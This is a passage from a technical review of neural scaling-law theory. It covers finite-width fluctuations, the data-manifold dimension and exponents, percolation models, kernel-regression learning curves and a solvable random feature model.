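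Geiger and colleagues tested their prediction on five-layer networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Once the networks were large enough to fit all 10,000 training images, the test error of single networks kept falling slowly as width increased. The error of the averaged output of 20 networks barely changed, so most of the benefit of greater width came from reducing the randomness of single networks.

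The gap between single networks and their average is predicted to shrink as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of parameters, which is equivalent to 1/w in the width w. A fit that left the exponent free gave N^(−0.42) instead. The team attributed the difference to the next term in the expansion, which falls only slightly faster, as N^(−3/4). Their fit with both terms has a local exponent of 0.42 at a million parameters, so the measurement is compatible with a limiting exponent of 1/2 but is not strong evidence for it.

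Single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 filters per layer classified 67 to 72 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the best wide ones, with 1,280 filters, reached about 77.5 per cent. Averaging 20 networks with 64 filters gave the highest accuracy, 80.7 per cent, with about a twentieth as many weights between hidden layers as one network with 1,280 filters. Some of this gain comes from removing randomness in the starting function, which does not shrink with width. But averages of wider networks did slightly worse, so the shift in f̄ at finite width improved accuracy here. Geiger and colleagues suggested that this might be because the kernel moves during training, which lets a finite network adapt its features.

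The 1/w argument also applies to networks that learn features at infinite width. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) cites earlier proofs that the predictions of these networks approach the limit with an error of order 1/√w, which gives a variance of order 1/w. The coefficient is harder to calculate because fluctuations in the kernel and in the predictions affect each other. The 1/w law can also fail late in training.

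### What the exponent of 1 requires

**A limit must exist.** For the data law, the model size must stay fixed. In the least-squares example, if N grows in proportion to D so that there are always two examples per parameter, the excess stays close to σ² however much data there is. The noise must also have finite variance, since otherwise σ² is infinite. For the width law, the starting weights must shrink at a suitable rate as the layers widen, as *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) notes. They must also not be concentrated in a few directions, since Atanasov and colleagues found other exponents in that case.

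**The loss must be smooth at the limit.** An estimate of a fair coin's probability of heads from 10,000 tosses is typically off by 0.005. With four times as many tosses, the absolute error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter. Absolute error has a kink at zero, where positive and negative deviations both raise it, so the first-order term no longer cancels and the exponent is 1/2. Hestness and colleagues obtained this 1/√D law for the counting model when they measured its error by absolute differences.

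Geiger and colleagues argue that classification error can vary smoothly when averaged over all inputs, even though each prediction jumps from right to wrong. A small change in the network moves the boundary between the classes slightly, and if the density of each class varies smoothly across the boundary, the first-order effects cancel as before. If the density has a sharp edge exactly at the boundary, they need not cancel, and the gap between the error and its limit can fall as 1/√w.

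**Training must be stable**, so that a small change in the data or the starting weights causes only a small change in the result. Training becomes unstable near the size at which a model can just fit its training set. In the least-squares example, the excess at 102 examples is a hundred times the noise variance. Geiger and colleagues found similar growth in the outputs of deep networks, which scaled roughly as 1/(N − N*) just above the threshold size N*. Averaging several networks stops helping there, because each one varies too much.

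The theory covers common training methods less well. Bahri and colleagues did not prove the 1/D law for training on small random batches, though they expect it to hold on average if settings such as the batch size stay fixed as the data grow. Barkeshli and colleagues trained their transformers on each example only once, so more data also meant more training steps. Their data exponents were between 0.55 and 0.75 on most of the random walks and word-pair tables, whereas counting would eventually give 1. They suggested that training for several passes might raise the exponents. Nikolaou and colleagues measured exponents of about 0.5, which match the value that the derivation gives when the first-order term does not vanish, but their experiments do not establish that this was the cause.

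**The 1/width rate requires the depth to stay fixed as the width grows.** According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the leading finite-width corrections to the test loss are proportional to the ratio of depth to width. At fixed depth, they fall as 1/w, where w is the width. If the depth grows as √w, they fall only as 1/√w, and if it grows in proportion to w, they do not shrink. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that, when depth grows in proportion to width, the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network remains random at initialisation and changes during training, however wide the network is.

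## How does the geometry of the data set the exponent?

Averaging explains how the loss approaches a plateau, but not how fast the plateau falls as the bottleneck eases. The leading explanation for that rate is geometric. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and almost every possible setting of those numbers looks like static. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the object's pose, its colour and the lighting. If realistic inputs form a smooth surface inside the space of all possible inputs, that surface is called a manifold, and its number of dimensions, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Photographs of one object on a turntable form a closed curve, so d = 1 however many pixels the camera has.

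### From distance to exponent

A trained network interpolates between its training examples, so its error on a new input depends on how far that input is from the nearest example. Placing one example in every cell of side 0.1 takes 10 examples on a line of length 1, 100 in a square of side 1 and 100 million in an eight-dimensional cube of side 1. In general, D examples spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface lie about D^(−1/d) apart, and halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples.

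Bahri and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. Let F be the true function, f the trained network, x a new input and x̂ the training example nearest to it. They assume that the network fits every example exactly, so f(x̂) = F(x̂). They also assume that both functions are Lipschitz, which means that moving a certain distance changes f by at most K_f times that distance, and F by at most K_F times. Then

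|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x̂)| + |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F) · |x − x̂|

If the loss grows at most in proportion to this difference, its average is at most a constant times D^(−1/d), so the exponent α_D is at least 1/d.

The theorem does not cover noisy labels. If two nearly identical photographs have different labels, a network that fits both must change steeply between them. K_f then grows as more data add more such pairs, so the bound no longer gives a fixed power of D.

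Even without noise, the bound is usually too pessimistic. Near its minimum, a smooth loss grows as the square of the difference between f and F, which improves the exponent to 2/d. If the network also matches the slope of F around each example, the remaining difference comes from the curvature of F and is proportional to the distance squared. Squaring that gives the fourth power of the distance, so the loss falls as D^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues write the general exponent as n/d, with n at least 2, and expect n to be at least 4 when the network is an accurate piecewise linear fit. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, are piecewise linear functions. Unlike the 1/d bound, n/d is an estimate of what happens for typical functions. (In lazily trained, infinitely wide networks, the dimension acts through the kernel's spectrum.)

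A one-dimensional example shows where the 4 comes from. If straight segments join m + 1 equally spaced points on the curve x² between 0 and 1, the average squared error is exactly 1/(30m⁴). Doubling the number of segments divides the error by 16, so the exponent is 4.

In higher dimensions the same reasoning gives much smaller exponents. The table lists how much more data it takes to halve the excess loss:

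| Intrinsic dimension d | Exponent 1/d (proved bound) | Exponent 2/d | Exponent 4/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 8 | 256 times | 16 times | 4 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 1,024 times | 32 times |
| 40 | about 1 trillion times | about 1 million times | 1,024 times |

Piecewise linear fits give an exponent of 0.5 for data of dimension d = 8 and 0.1 for d = 40. The exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 that Hestness and colleagues measured would correspond to dimensions of about 57 to 11.

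### The same argument for parameters

When data are plentiful, the number of parameters limits the resolution instead. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, divided a d-dimensional cube into N small cubes of side s = N^(−1/d) and considered a model that predicts a constant in each. Its error is proportional to s, so the squared error falls as s², or N^(−2/d). If the model fits a linear function in each cube, its error is proportional to s² and the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). Cross-entropy gives the same exponent, because the excess loss is approximately a weighted sum of squared errors in the predicted probabilities. The journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, appeared in 2022.

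To apply this to neural networks, Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that N still sets the effective number of linear pieces. A ReLU network can have far more pieces than parameters, but it cannot adjust them all independently. Bahri and colleagues proved a weaker result without using cubes. If the network matches F at N randomly chosen points, the distance argument bounds the loss by a constant times N^(−1/d).

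The geometric picture would explain why different architectures often have similar exponents, since they may all find a surface of the same dimension d in the same data. It would also explain why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. Making the resolution ten times finer takes 10^d times as many parameters, so even a modest range of resolutions covers many orders of magnitude in model size.

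Some functions are easier to learn than others of the same dimension. If the target is a sum of separate functions of different inputs, separate parts of the network can learn each function. The exponent then depends on the largest dimension among these functions instead of the total. For this reason, Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent and expect generic functions to reach that limit.

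### Tests with a known dimension

To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan measured d separately. They took the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer, which assign each input a position in space, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are evenly spread locally, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within the ball of radius r₂. The chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds μ is therefore μ^(−d). In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with one in 256 in eight dimensions.

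Sharma and Kaplan then trained student networks to imitate randomly initialised teacher networks that used between 2 and 19 inputs. Training data was unlimited, so only the students' size limited their performance. Across the tasks, 4/α_N was almost equal to the measured d. It matched the number of inputs less closely, since that number grew about 5.5 times as fast as 1/α_N instead of 4 times. This was partly because random teachers often compute rather simple functions. When they used the most non-linear of 5,000 teachers, the factor fell to 4.6.

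Two further experiments tested the reasoning more directly. Changing the loss from the squared error to the error raised to a power p should change the exponent from 4/d to 2p/d, and it did for a teacher with d of about 7. Sharma and Kaplan also added the outputs of teachers with separate inputs. For three teachers with three inputs each, the measured dimension was roughly the sum of the individual teachers' dimensions, but 4/α_N stayed close to 3. When they combined a three-input teacher with a six-input one, the six-input teacher determined the exponent.

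Bahri and colleagues ran the corresponding test for data. They used teachers with 2 to 9 inputs and trained wider students on datasets of increasing size. The exponents closely matched 4/d, where d is the number of inputs. They found the same match when they varied the student's size.

Both teams had designed their data to suit the theory. Particle physics offers a more independent test, because physical laws fix the dimension in advance. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict squared scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. A collision that produces m particles has d = 3m − 4, and the labels contain almost no noise. The team fitted data exponents for eleven kinds of collision, and their fully connected networks with a million parameters gave these results:

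| Particles produced | d | 4/d | Measured α_D | α_D × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.72 and 2.24 | 3.4 and 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.23 to 1.93 | 6.1 to 9.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 7.5 to 8.0 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 8.4 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises, as the theory predicts, and almost always exceeds 4/d, the estimate for piecewise linear fits. But the last column varies from about 4 in two dimensions to about 8 in eight or eleven, where the exponents are twice that estimate. Bahl and colleagues had expected 4/d to be too low, because networks can capture some of the curvature around each example.

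The exception is a two-particle process with an exponent of 1.72, below the supposed minimum of 2. The team suggests that its amplitude rises too sharply in some directions for a linear fit to work there. The value 4/d is therefore a minimum only for sufficiently smooth targets.

The formula 4/d can also be a poor guide to how much data a task needs. For one process with d = 8, the team fitted an exponent of 0.94 to two training runs, on 100 and about 320 examples, and correctly predicted that the loss would reach 0.001 at about 17,000 examples. Using 4/d = 0.5 would have given 560,000.

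### Images

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Sharma and Kaplan varied the width of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that 4/α_N matched the measured d well. However, even their smallest networks had a higher loss on test images than on training images, so the data were not effectively unlimited. The power laws were less clear on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Bahri and colleagues compared 4/α_D with measured dimensions on standard image datasets and found no clear relation for either of the two architectures they tried.

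They had more success changing the data. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another collection of photographs, into broader categories, the loss at each dataset size changed but the exponent did not. When they added random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 images, the exponent changed with the strength of the noise.

One geometric explanation for the difference is that merging classes leaves every image where it was, while independent noise in each pixel pushes images in every direction off the surface they lie on. Bahri and colleagues concluded that these networks may mostly learn the structure of the images and little that is specific to the classification task. This conclusion does not fit well with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the data manifold, which includes only the features that matter for the task. On that definition, broader categories could have required fewer features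 and so raised the exponent.

### Text

The argument assumes that inputs can change gradually, but text consists of discrete tokens, and no sentence lies halfway between "the cat slept" and "the cat left". A language model converts tokens into vectors, so its activations could still form a smooth surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) disputes this for the vectors that represent single tokens. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) gives theorems relating error to model size and data for transformers whose inputs lie on a low-dimensional manifold. It is not yet known whether text meets that assumption or, if it does, what the value of d is.

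Sharma and Kaplan estimated d from the last layer of a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters, using the final token of 10,000 separate passages, and got a value above 90. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent α_N of 0.076 for language models, which gives 4/α_N ≈ 53. The exponent is therefore well above 4/d, which is consistent with 4/d being a lower bound but not with the two being equal. Sharma and Kaplan's tests on artificial data also showed that the neighbour method is reliable only up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimates d beyond that.

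The estimate depends heavily on which points go into it. When Sharma and Kaplan used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, d was about 7. They suggested that one number may not be enough to describe the geometry of text. More recent estimates are also far below 90. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 for three model families, including GPT-2. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38, regardless of model size.

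It is also unclear which exponent to compare with d. The theory describes the excess loss, and the Chinchilla law's exponent for that loss, 0.34, gives 4/α_N ≈ 12 rather than 53. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead converts exponents to dimensions with 2/α, which would give about 6, and describes such values as order-of-magnitude estimates. For dimensions between 5 and 90, 4/d ranges from 0.8 to 0.04. This range includes both 0.34 and 0.076, so current measurements of d hardly test the theory for text.

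A method for estimating d can return a plausible number when no manifold exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) demonstrates this for networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, with the modulus as the number of hours. The fitted scaling exponent looked stable for any one modulus but changed by about half between moduli, which the manifold argument does not explain. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, conclude that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of modern language models, and they base their own theory on the statistics of text.

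### Clusters as well as surfaces

Data might also form many separate pieces. A language model can write sonnets, computer code and chess moves, and training on one may not improve the others. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, modelled both this case and a single manifold using percolation theory, the study of how randomly linked sites join into clusters.

Brill divides the input space into a grid and links neighbouring cells at random. A link means that the same function gives the right answer in both cells, so a network can generalise from one to the other. If links are rare, the grid contains only finite clusters. Above a critical density of links, one giant cluster stretches across the whole grid. That cluster acts as a data manifold, and the exponent is again n/d. In grids with at least six dimensions, the cluster's dimension is 4 at the critical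 density. It rises towards the dimension of the grid as links become more common.

At the critical density itself, clusters of all sizes exist. Each large cluster has dimension 4, and Brill derives that the k-th largest contains a share of the inputs proportional to 1/k². A training set of D examples will probably include a cluster only if k is below about √D. The clusters it misses together contain about 1/√D of the inputs, which gives a data exponent of 0.5. The error within the clusters it does include falls faster, as D^(−n/4), or 1/D for a piecewise linear fit, so the missed clusters dominate the loss as D grows.

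If a model can learn one cluster with each of its independently adjustable units, the combined share of the unlearned clusters is inversely proportional to the number of units, so the exponent for model size is 1.

These values would be universal, because percolation exponents at the critical density do not depend on the details of a high-dimensional grid. Brill argues that useful datasets should lie near this density, because with far fewer links a network could only memorise, and with far more it would learn too slowly. But the data exponents that Bahri and colleagues measured for image classifiers ranged from 0.26 to 0.58, so a single universal value cannot account for them all.

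The 1/k² rule also depends on how the clusters enter the dataset. It holds if we build the dataset by repeatedly picking a random cell and including the cluster around it, which favours large clusters. In percolation theory, the number of clusters of size s at the critical density falls as s^(−5/2), so if each cluster on the grid counts only once, the k-th largest shrinks as k^(−2/3), which is too slow to produce these scaling laws.

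Brill tested the predictions on simulated clusters and found good agreement over 50 random repetitions. But the simulation grew each cluster from a starting cell, which favours large clusters in the same way, so it could not reveal this problem. The learner was also a modified nearest-neighbour method that was given each point's cluster. The experiment therefore supports the calculation for data built this way, but provides no evidence that real data have such clusters or that neural networks would learn them in this order.

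The predicted data exponent of 0.5 is higher than the Chinchilla law's 0.28 and the later refit's 0.37, which Brill takes as a sign that language models could learn more efficiently from data. For model size, the prediction depends on how many parameters make up one adjustable unit. If every parameter counts as one unit, the exponent is 1. If the number of units grows in proportion to the model's width, Brill estimates an exponent of 0.39 for the Chinchilla family of models, close to the measured 0.34. Brill does not choose between these two ways of counting units, so the closer match only weakly supports the theory.

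## What do infinitely wide networks predict?

The manifold argument estimates the exponent from the dimension of the data alone. For an infinitely wide, lazily trained network, theorists can calculate the whole learning curve, which is the test loss as a function of the amount of data. The calculation also uses the kernel and the target function, so it shows how each affects the exponent.

### Training as kernel regression

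Because the kernel Θ(x, x′) stays fixed at infinite width, the training equation is linear and has an exact solution. Let y be the list of D training labels, K the D × D table of kernel values between training examples, and k(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training example. With squared error and very small steps, the errors r on the training examples obey

dr/dt = −K r

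and so shrink exponentially to zero. Meanwhile the output at x changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀr. If the output starts at zero, adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

This formula is kernel regression. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) used it to calculate the learning curves of wide networks. With a single training example, the prediction is y₁·Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁), which equals the label at x₁ and shrinks as x becomes less similar to x₁. With more examples, K⁻¹ corrects for their similarity to each other, so two nearly identical photographs do not count twice.

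Kernel regression often includes a ridge penalty ρ, which replaces K with K + ρI and keeps the function from fitting every example exactly. Training a network until its training error vanishes corresponds to ρ = 0. Stopping earlier has much the same effect as a positive ridge.

### Strong and weak components

A kernel is a sum of simpler components:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_i λ_i φ_i(x) φ_i(x′)

The eigenfunctions φ_i are fixed patterns over the inputs. Each has an average square of 1 over the data, and different ones are uncorrelated. The eigenvalues λ_i, in decreasing order, measure the strength of each pattern in the kernel. For inputs spread evenly around a circle and a kernel that depends only on distance, the eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and low-frequency waves usually have larger eigenvalues than high-frequency ones. The decomposition depends on both the kernel and the input distribution,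 so the same network has a different spectrum on a different dataset.

The target function is also a sum of these patterns, F(x) = Σ c_i φ_i(x), and c_i² is its power in component i. Many functions fit all D examples. Kernel regression selects the one with the smallest norm, which is the sum of its squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue. Weak components add a lot to the norm, so the solution relies on strong ones where it can. D examples provide D equations, enough to fix about D coefficients. The network therefore learns roughly the D strongest components, and the rest of the target remains as error:

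L ≈ Σ_{i>D} c_i²

Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, proposed this rule after solving a special case exactly.

Suppose now that the eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+a)), with a above zero. The simplest assumption about the target is that its power follows the eigenvalues, so that c_i² is proportional to λ_i. A random function built from the network's own features, with equally large random weights on all of them, has this property on average, and such a target is called generic here. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

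L ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^(−(1+a)) dx = D^(−a) / a

The data exponent α_D is therefore a, the amount by which the spectral exponent exceeds 1.

### The effective ridge

In reality the network does not learn D components perfectly and ignore the others. Bordelon and colleagues found that, averaged over training sets, it learns a fraction

s_i = Dλ_i / (Dλ_i + κ)

of component i. The number κ is the effective ridge, and it solves

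κ = ρ + Σ_i κλ_i / (κ + Dλ_i)

If ρ is zero, dividing this equation by κ shows that the fractions s_i add up to D. This is the precise sense in which the network learns D components from D examples.

The effective ridge is positive even without an explicit ridge penalty. The many weak components let the function bend slightly near each example to fit it. This leaves less for the strong components to fit, just as a penalty would. Atanasov and colleagues describe this as renormalisation, the physicists' term for replacing a quantity with an effective value that accounts for fine detail.

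Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, extended the theory to labels with noise of variance σ². In the notation used here, their formula is

L − σ² = [ Σ_i c_i²(1 − s_i)² + σ²γ ] / (1 − γ), where γ = (1/D) Σ_i s_i²

Ordinary least squares is a special case. If N components have equal nonzero eigenvalues, the other eigenvalues are zero and D is larger than N, then κ is zero, s_i is 1 for each of the N components and γ is N/D. The excess loss is σ²N/(D − N), which agrees with the exact result for Gaussian inputs when D − N is large.

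For a power-law spectrum without a ridge, the equation for κ has a simple approximate solution. The component that the network has half learned has rank

m = D · (1 + a) · sin(π/(1 + a)) / π

The rank m is 0.64D for a = 1 and 0.19D for a = 0.2. For a = 1, the network learns 99 per cent of the component at rank m/10 and 1 per cent of the one at rank 10m. Since m is proportional to D, κ falls as D^(−a). For a noiseless generic target with c_i² = λ_i, the loss formula reduces to L = κ, so the exponent is again a. The coefficient is different, however. For a = 1 the loss is 2.47/D, whereas the sum over the tail gave 1/D.

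The derivation is not fully rigorous. Bordelon and colleagues worked out how the average error changes when one more example arrives, and approximated the average of a ratio by the ratio of the averages. They got the same answer with the replica method, an unproven technique from statistical physics. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, later proved a formula for the test error when the features are Gaussian.

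The formula works well on real images, even though their features are not Gaussian. Bordelon and colleagues applied it to 8,000 MNIST digits and a three-layer network, and the calculated curve matched both kernel regression and the trained network. Canatar and colleagues found the same agreement on artificial data for a network with 50,000 hidden neurons, until the training set became large enough for the finite width to matter.

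The loss follows a power law only if the spectrum does. When inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and the roughly d^k/k! polynomials of degree k share one eigenvalue. In 100 dimensions the network therefore needs about 100 examples to learn the linear part of the target, 5,000 for the quadratic part and 170,000 for the cubic part. The loss falls in steps, and with noisy labels it can rise for a while within a step.

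### Smoothness and dimension

Bahri and colleagues illustrate the connection between the spectrum and the geometry of the data with a d-dimensional torus, where each of the d coordinates wraps around like an angle. If the kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, its eigenfunctions are waves with a whole-number frequency in each direction. About n^d waves have frequencies up to n, so the i-th wave, in order of increasing frequency, has a frequency of about i^(1/d).

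The smoother the kernel, the weaker its fast waves. If it has t continuous derivatives, the eigenvalue of a wave with frequency n falls at least as fast as n^(−(d+t)). Substituting n = i^(1/d) gives

λ_i ∝ i^(−(1 + t/d))

for a kernel that is no smoother than this requires, and so a = t/d. Smooth kernels on other d-dimensional spaces obey the same bound.

| Dimension d | Exponent for t = 2 | Exponent for t = 5 |
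|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

In ten dimensions, halving the loss takes 32 times as much data with t = 2 but 4 times as much with t = 5. The dimension d is a property of the data and t of the network. The activation function affects t because one with a kink, such as ReLU, produces a less smooth kernel than one without. The exponent depends on both d and t, so a measured value of 0.2 could mean d = 10 and t = 2 or d = 25 and t = 5.

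The effect of depth is less clear. Canatar and colleagues calculated that the eigenvalues of deeper ReLU networks fall more slowly at first, which acts like a stronger ridge penalty on the simplest components. But the exponent depends on the tail of the spectrum, which their calculation for low polynomial degrees does not determine.

The torus example also changes two things at once. A generic target is as rough as the kernel itself, so raising t makes the target smoother as well as the network. Spigler and colleagues separated the two by letting one kernel generate the target and another learn it. If t_T describes the smoothness of the first and t_S that of the second, their theorem becomes

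α_D = min( t_T, 2(d + t_S) ) / d

With d = 10 and t_T = 2, the exponent is 0.2 whether the learning kernel has t_S = 2 or 5. With t_S = 2, the learning kernel limits the exponent only if t_T exceeds 24, which requires an extremely smooth target. So over a wide range of target smoothness, the exponent depends on the target and the data dimension, and the choice of kernel changes only the coefficient.

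The second term in the theorem comes from the strongest components. The network never learns them perfectly, and their remaining error falls only as D^(−2(d + t_S)/d). The Laplace kernel, a common choice, decays exponentially with distance and has t = 1. In one dimension its exponent therefore cannot exceed 4, which is also the exponent for fitting a smooth curve with straight segments.

Spigler and colleagues proved the theorem for examples on a regular grid. In their simulations with random points on spheres, the measured exponents approached the predicted ones as the amount of data grew.

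### Source and capacity

Real labels need not be generic, so statisticians describe a learning problem with two numbers. The capacity exponent is the rate at which the eigenvalues fall, 1 + a in the notation used here. The source exponent, r, describes how well the target matches the kernel, through

c_i² ∝ i^(−(1+q)), with q = 2(1 + a)r

A larger r means more of the target's power is in strong components. The target has a finite norm only if r is above 1/2. A generic target has q = a, so r = a/(2(1 + a)), which is always below 1/2.

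Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, worked out how the excess loss falls for every combination of noise and ridge. The main cases, for r below 1, are:

| Labels | Ridge | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | None | q |
| Noisy, little data | None, or the best for each D | q |
| Noisy, much data | None | 0 |
| Noisy, much data | The best for each D | q/(1 + q) |

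If r is above 1, the formula for q uses 1 in place of r, because the error in the strongest components then dominates.

The noiseless exponent follows from the sum over unlearned components, which falls as D^(−q). With noisy labels and no ridge, the network fits the noise too, and the loss levels off. For a power-law spectrum, the formula of Canatar and colleagues gives a plateau at an excess loss of aσ². If a is 0.2, fitting the noise exactly adds only a fifth of the noise variance to the loss, because most of the noise goes into the many weak components, where it contributes little error.

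A well-chosen ridge removes the plateau. Suppose it restricts the network to about m components. The unlearned part of the target contributes an error of about m^(−q), and the noise contributes about σ²m/D, as in least squares with m parameters. The best m balances these errors at about (D/σ²)^(1/(1+q)), and both then fall as D^(−q/(1+q)). This exponent is below 1, the value for a model of fixed size, because the best m keeps growing with the data. A badly chosen ridge can lower the exponent even without noise. Bordelon and colleagues showed that if ρ stays constant as the data grow, the exponent for a generic target eventually drops from a to a/(1 + a).

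The loss changes from the fast rate to the slow one when the noiseless loss has fallen to about the level of the noise. For q below 1, this happens at D = (1/σ²)^(1/q), up to a constant factor. With a noise variance of 0.01, that is 10,000 examples for q = 0.5 but 10^20 for q = 0.1. Even with that many examples, the two exponents for q = 0.1 would be hard to tell apart, because they are 0.1 and 0.09.

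This crossover explains why classical statistics gave the exponent q/(1 + q), while newer calculations by Spigler, Bordelon and their colleagues gave the larger value q. Cui and colleagues showed that the difference came from noise. The classical theory assumed noisy labels and a tuned ridge, while the newer work assumed noiseless labels. This replaced an earlier suggestion that the classical results describe the worst case and the newer ones the typical case.

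### Exponents on real data

Spigler and colleagues measured learning curves for kernel methods on two tasks, separating odd from even digits in MNIST and separating two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. It was nearly the same for the Laplace kernel as for the much smoother Gaussian kernel, and nearly the same for squared error as for classification error.

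They then predicted the exponents without using the learning curves. They computed the eigenvectors of the kernel on a large sample, measured the power of the labels in each and added up the power beyond rank D. This gave exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the measured values.

The exponents are surprisingly large for images with so many pixels. If the dimension of the data were the number of pixels, the theorem would require the target functions for both datasets to have about 150 derivatives. Spigler and colleagues instead estimated the dimension from how quickly the distance between nearest neighbours shrinks as images are added, and found about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, two or three derivatives are enough.

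Cui and colleagues fitted the capacity and source exponents to several datasets. One of them lists 81 properties of superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature at which each becomes superconducting. The last two columns below follow from their fits:

| Data | Kernel | 1 + a | r | Exponent if the target were generic (a) | Exponent for the actual labels (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
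| MNIST | Polynomial | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.097 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Polynomial | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Superconductors | Gaussian | 2.7 | 0.046 | 1.7 | 0.25 |

The values of q agreed well with the measured learning curves, although the fits depend somewhat on the range of ranks used. When the team added noise to the Fashion-MNIST labels and used no ridge, a single curve showed both the fast fall and the plateau.

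The spectrum alone would have given poor predictions. On MNIST, a is three times as large for the Gaussian kernel as for the polynomial one, yet the exponents for the actual labels are almost equal. For the superconductors, assuming a generic target would overestimate the exponent about sevenfold. Using one kernel, Canatar and colleagues found nearly identical spectra for telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The loss still fell faster for 0s and 1s, because those labels had more of their power in the strongest components.

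However, predicting the exponent in this way requires the labels of a large sample, including many that the network has not trained on. The theory derives the rate at which the loss falls from the rate at which the labels' power falls, but it does not explain why the labels' power falls at that rate. It also does not explain why two quite different kernels give almost the same exponent on the same images, which Spigler and colleagues left as an open question.

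### Fixed features

The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training, so the architecture and the input distribution determine which components are strong, regardless of the labels. In a network that learns features, training can strengthen the components relevant to the task. Bahri and colleagues found signs of this on CIFAR-10, where fully trained networks had clearly larger exponents than models with fixed features.

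Later extensions of the theory keep this assumption. Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, calculated how the loss changes during training and recovered the formula of Canatar and colleagues for long training times, but their method covers only linearised networks. The formula can still describe a trained network whose features are frozen, and Loureiro and colleagues matched the learning curves of models that used such features. However, the formula cannot predict which features training will produce.

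## What happens when data and model size are both finite?

The calculations so far let either the width or the amount of data grow without limit. Theorists can also solve the random feature model with both finite, and a single formula contains all four scaling laws. Small changes to the model produce width exponents other than 1, so the model also shows what the universal value of 1 depends on.

### The model

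Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, describe each input by M hidden coordinates x_i. These are independent Gaussian variables whose variances follow a power law:

λ_i = i^(−(1+a))

The label is a weighted sum of all the coordinates, y = Σ v_i x_i, with random weights v_i of variance 1, so it is a generic target in the sense of the previous section. The model has no direct access to the coordinates. It receives N features, each a random mixture of them:

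φ_j = Σ_i u_ji x_i

The numbers u_ji are drawn from a standard Gaussian and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the N output weights θ_j to minimise the squared error on D examples plus a ridge penalty ρ Σ θ_j².

The model is linear in the hidden coordinates, but these stand for the components of a kernel, which can be highly non-linear functions of the raw input. In a real network, the activation functions create these components. When Maloney and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images through a random ReLU layer, the power law in the spectrum extended to about the smaller of N and D, however few pixels the images had. In the linear model, the power law also extends that far as long as M is larger than both N and D.

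### The loss without a ridge

Measured in squared error, the average loss is

L = Δ(N) / (1 − N/D) for N < D

L = Δ(D) / (1 − D/N) for N > D

where Δ(m) is the solution of

Σ_i λ_i / (Δ + mλ_i) = 1

This is the equation for the effective ridge in the previous section, with ρ = 0 and the smaller of N and D in place of the number of examples. For a power-law spectrum that extends far beyond m,

Δ(m) ≈ k · m^(−a), with k = [ (π/(1+a)) / sin(π/(1+a)) ]^(1+a)

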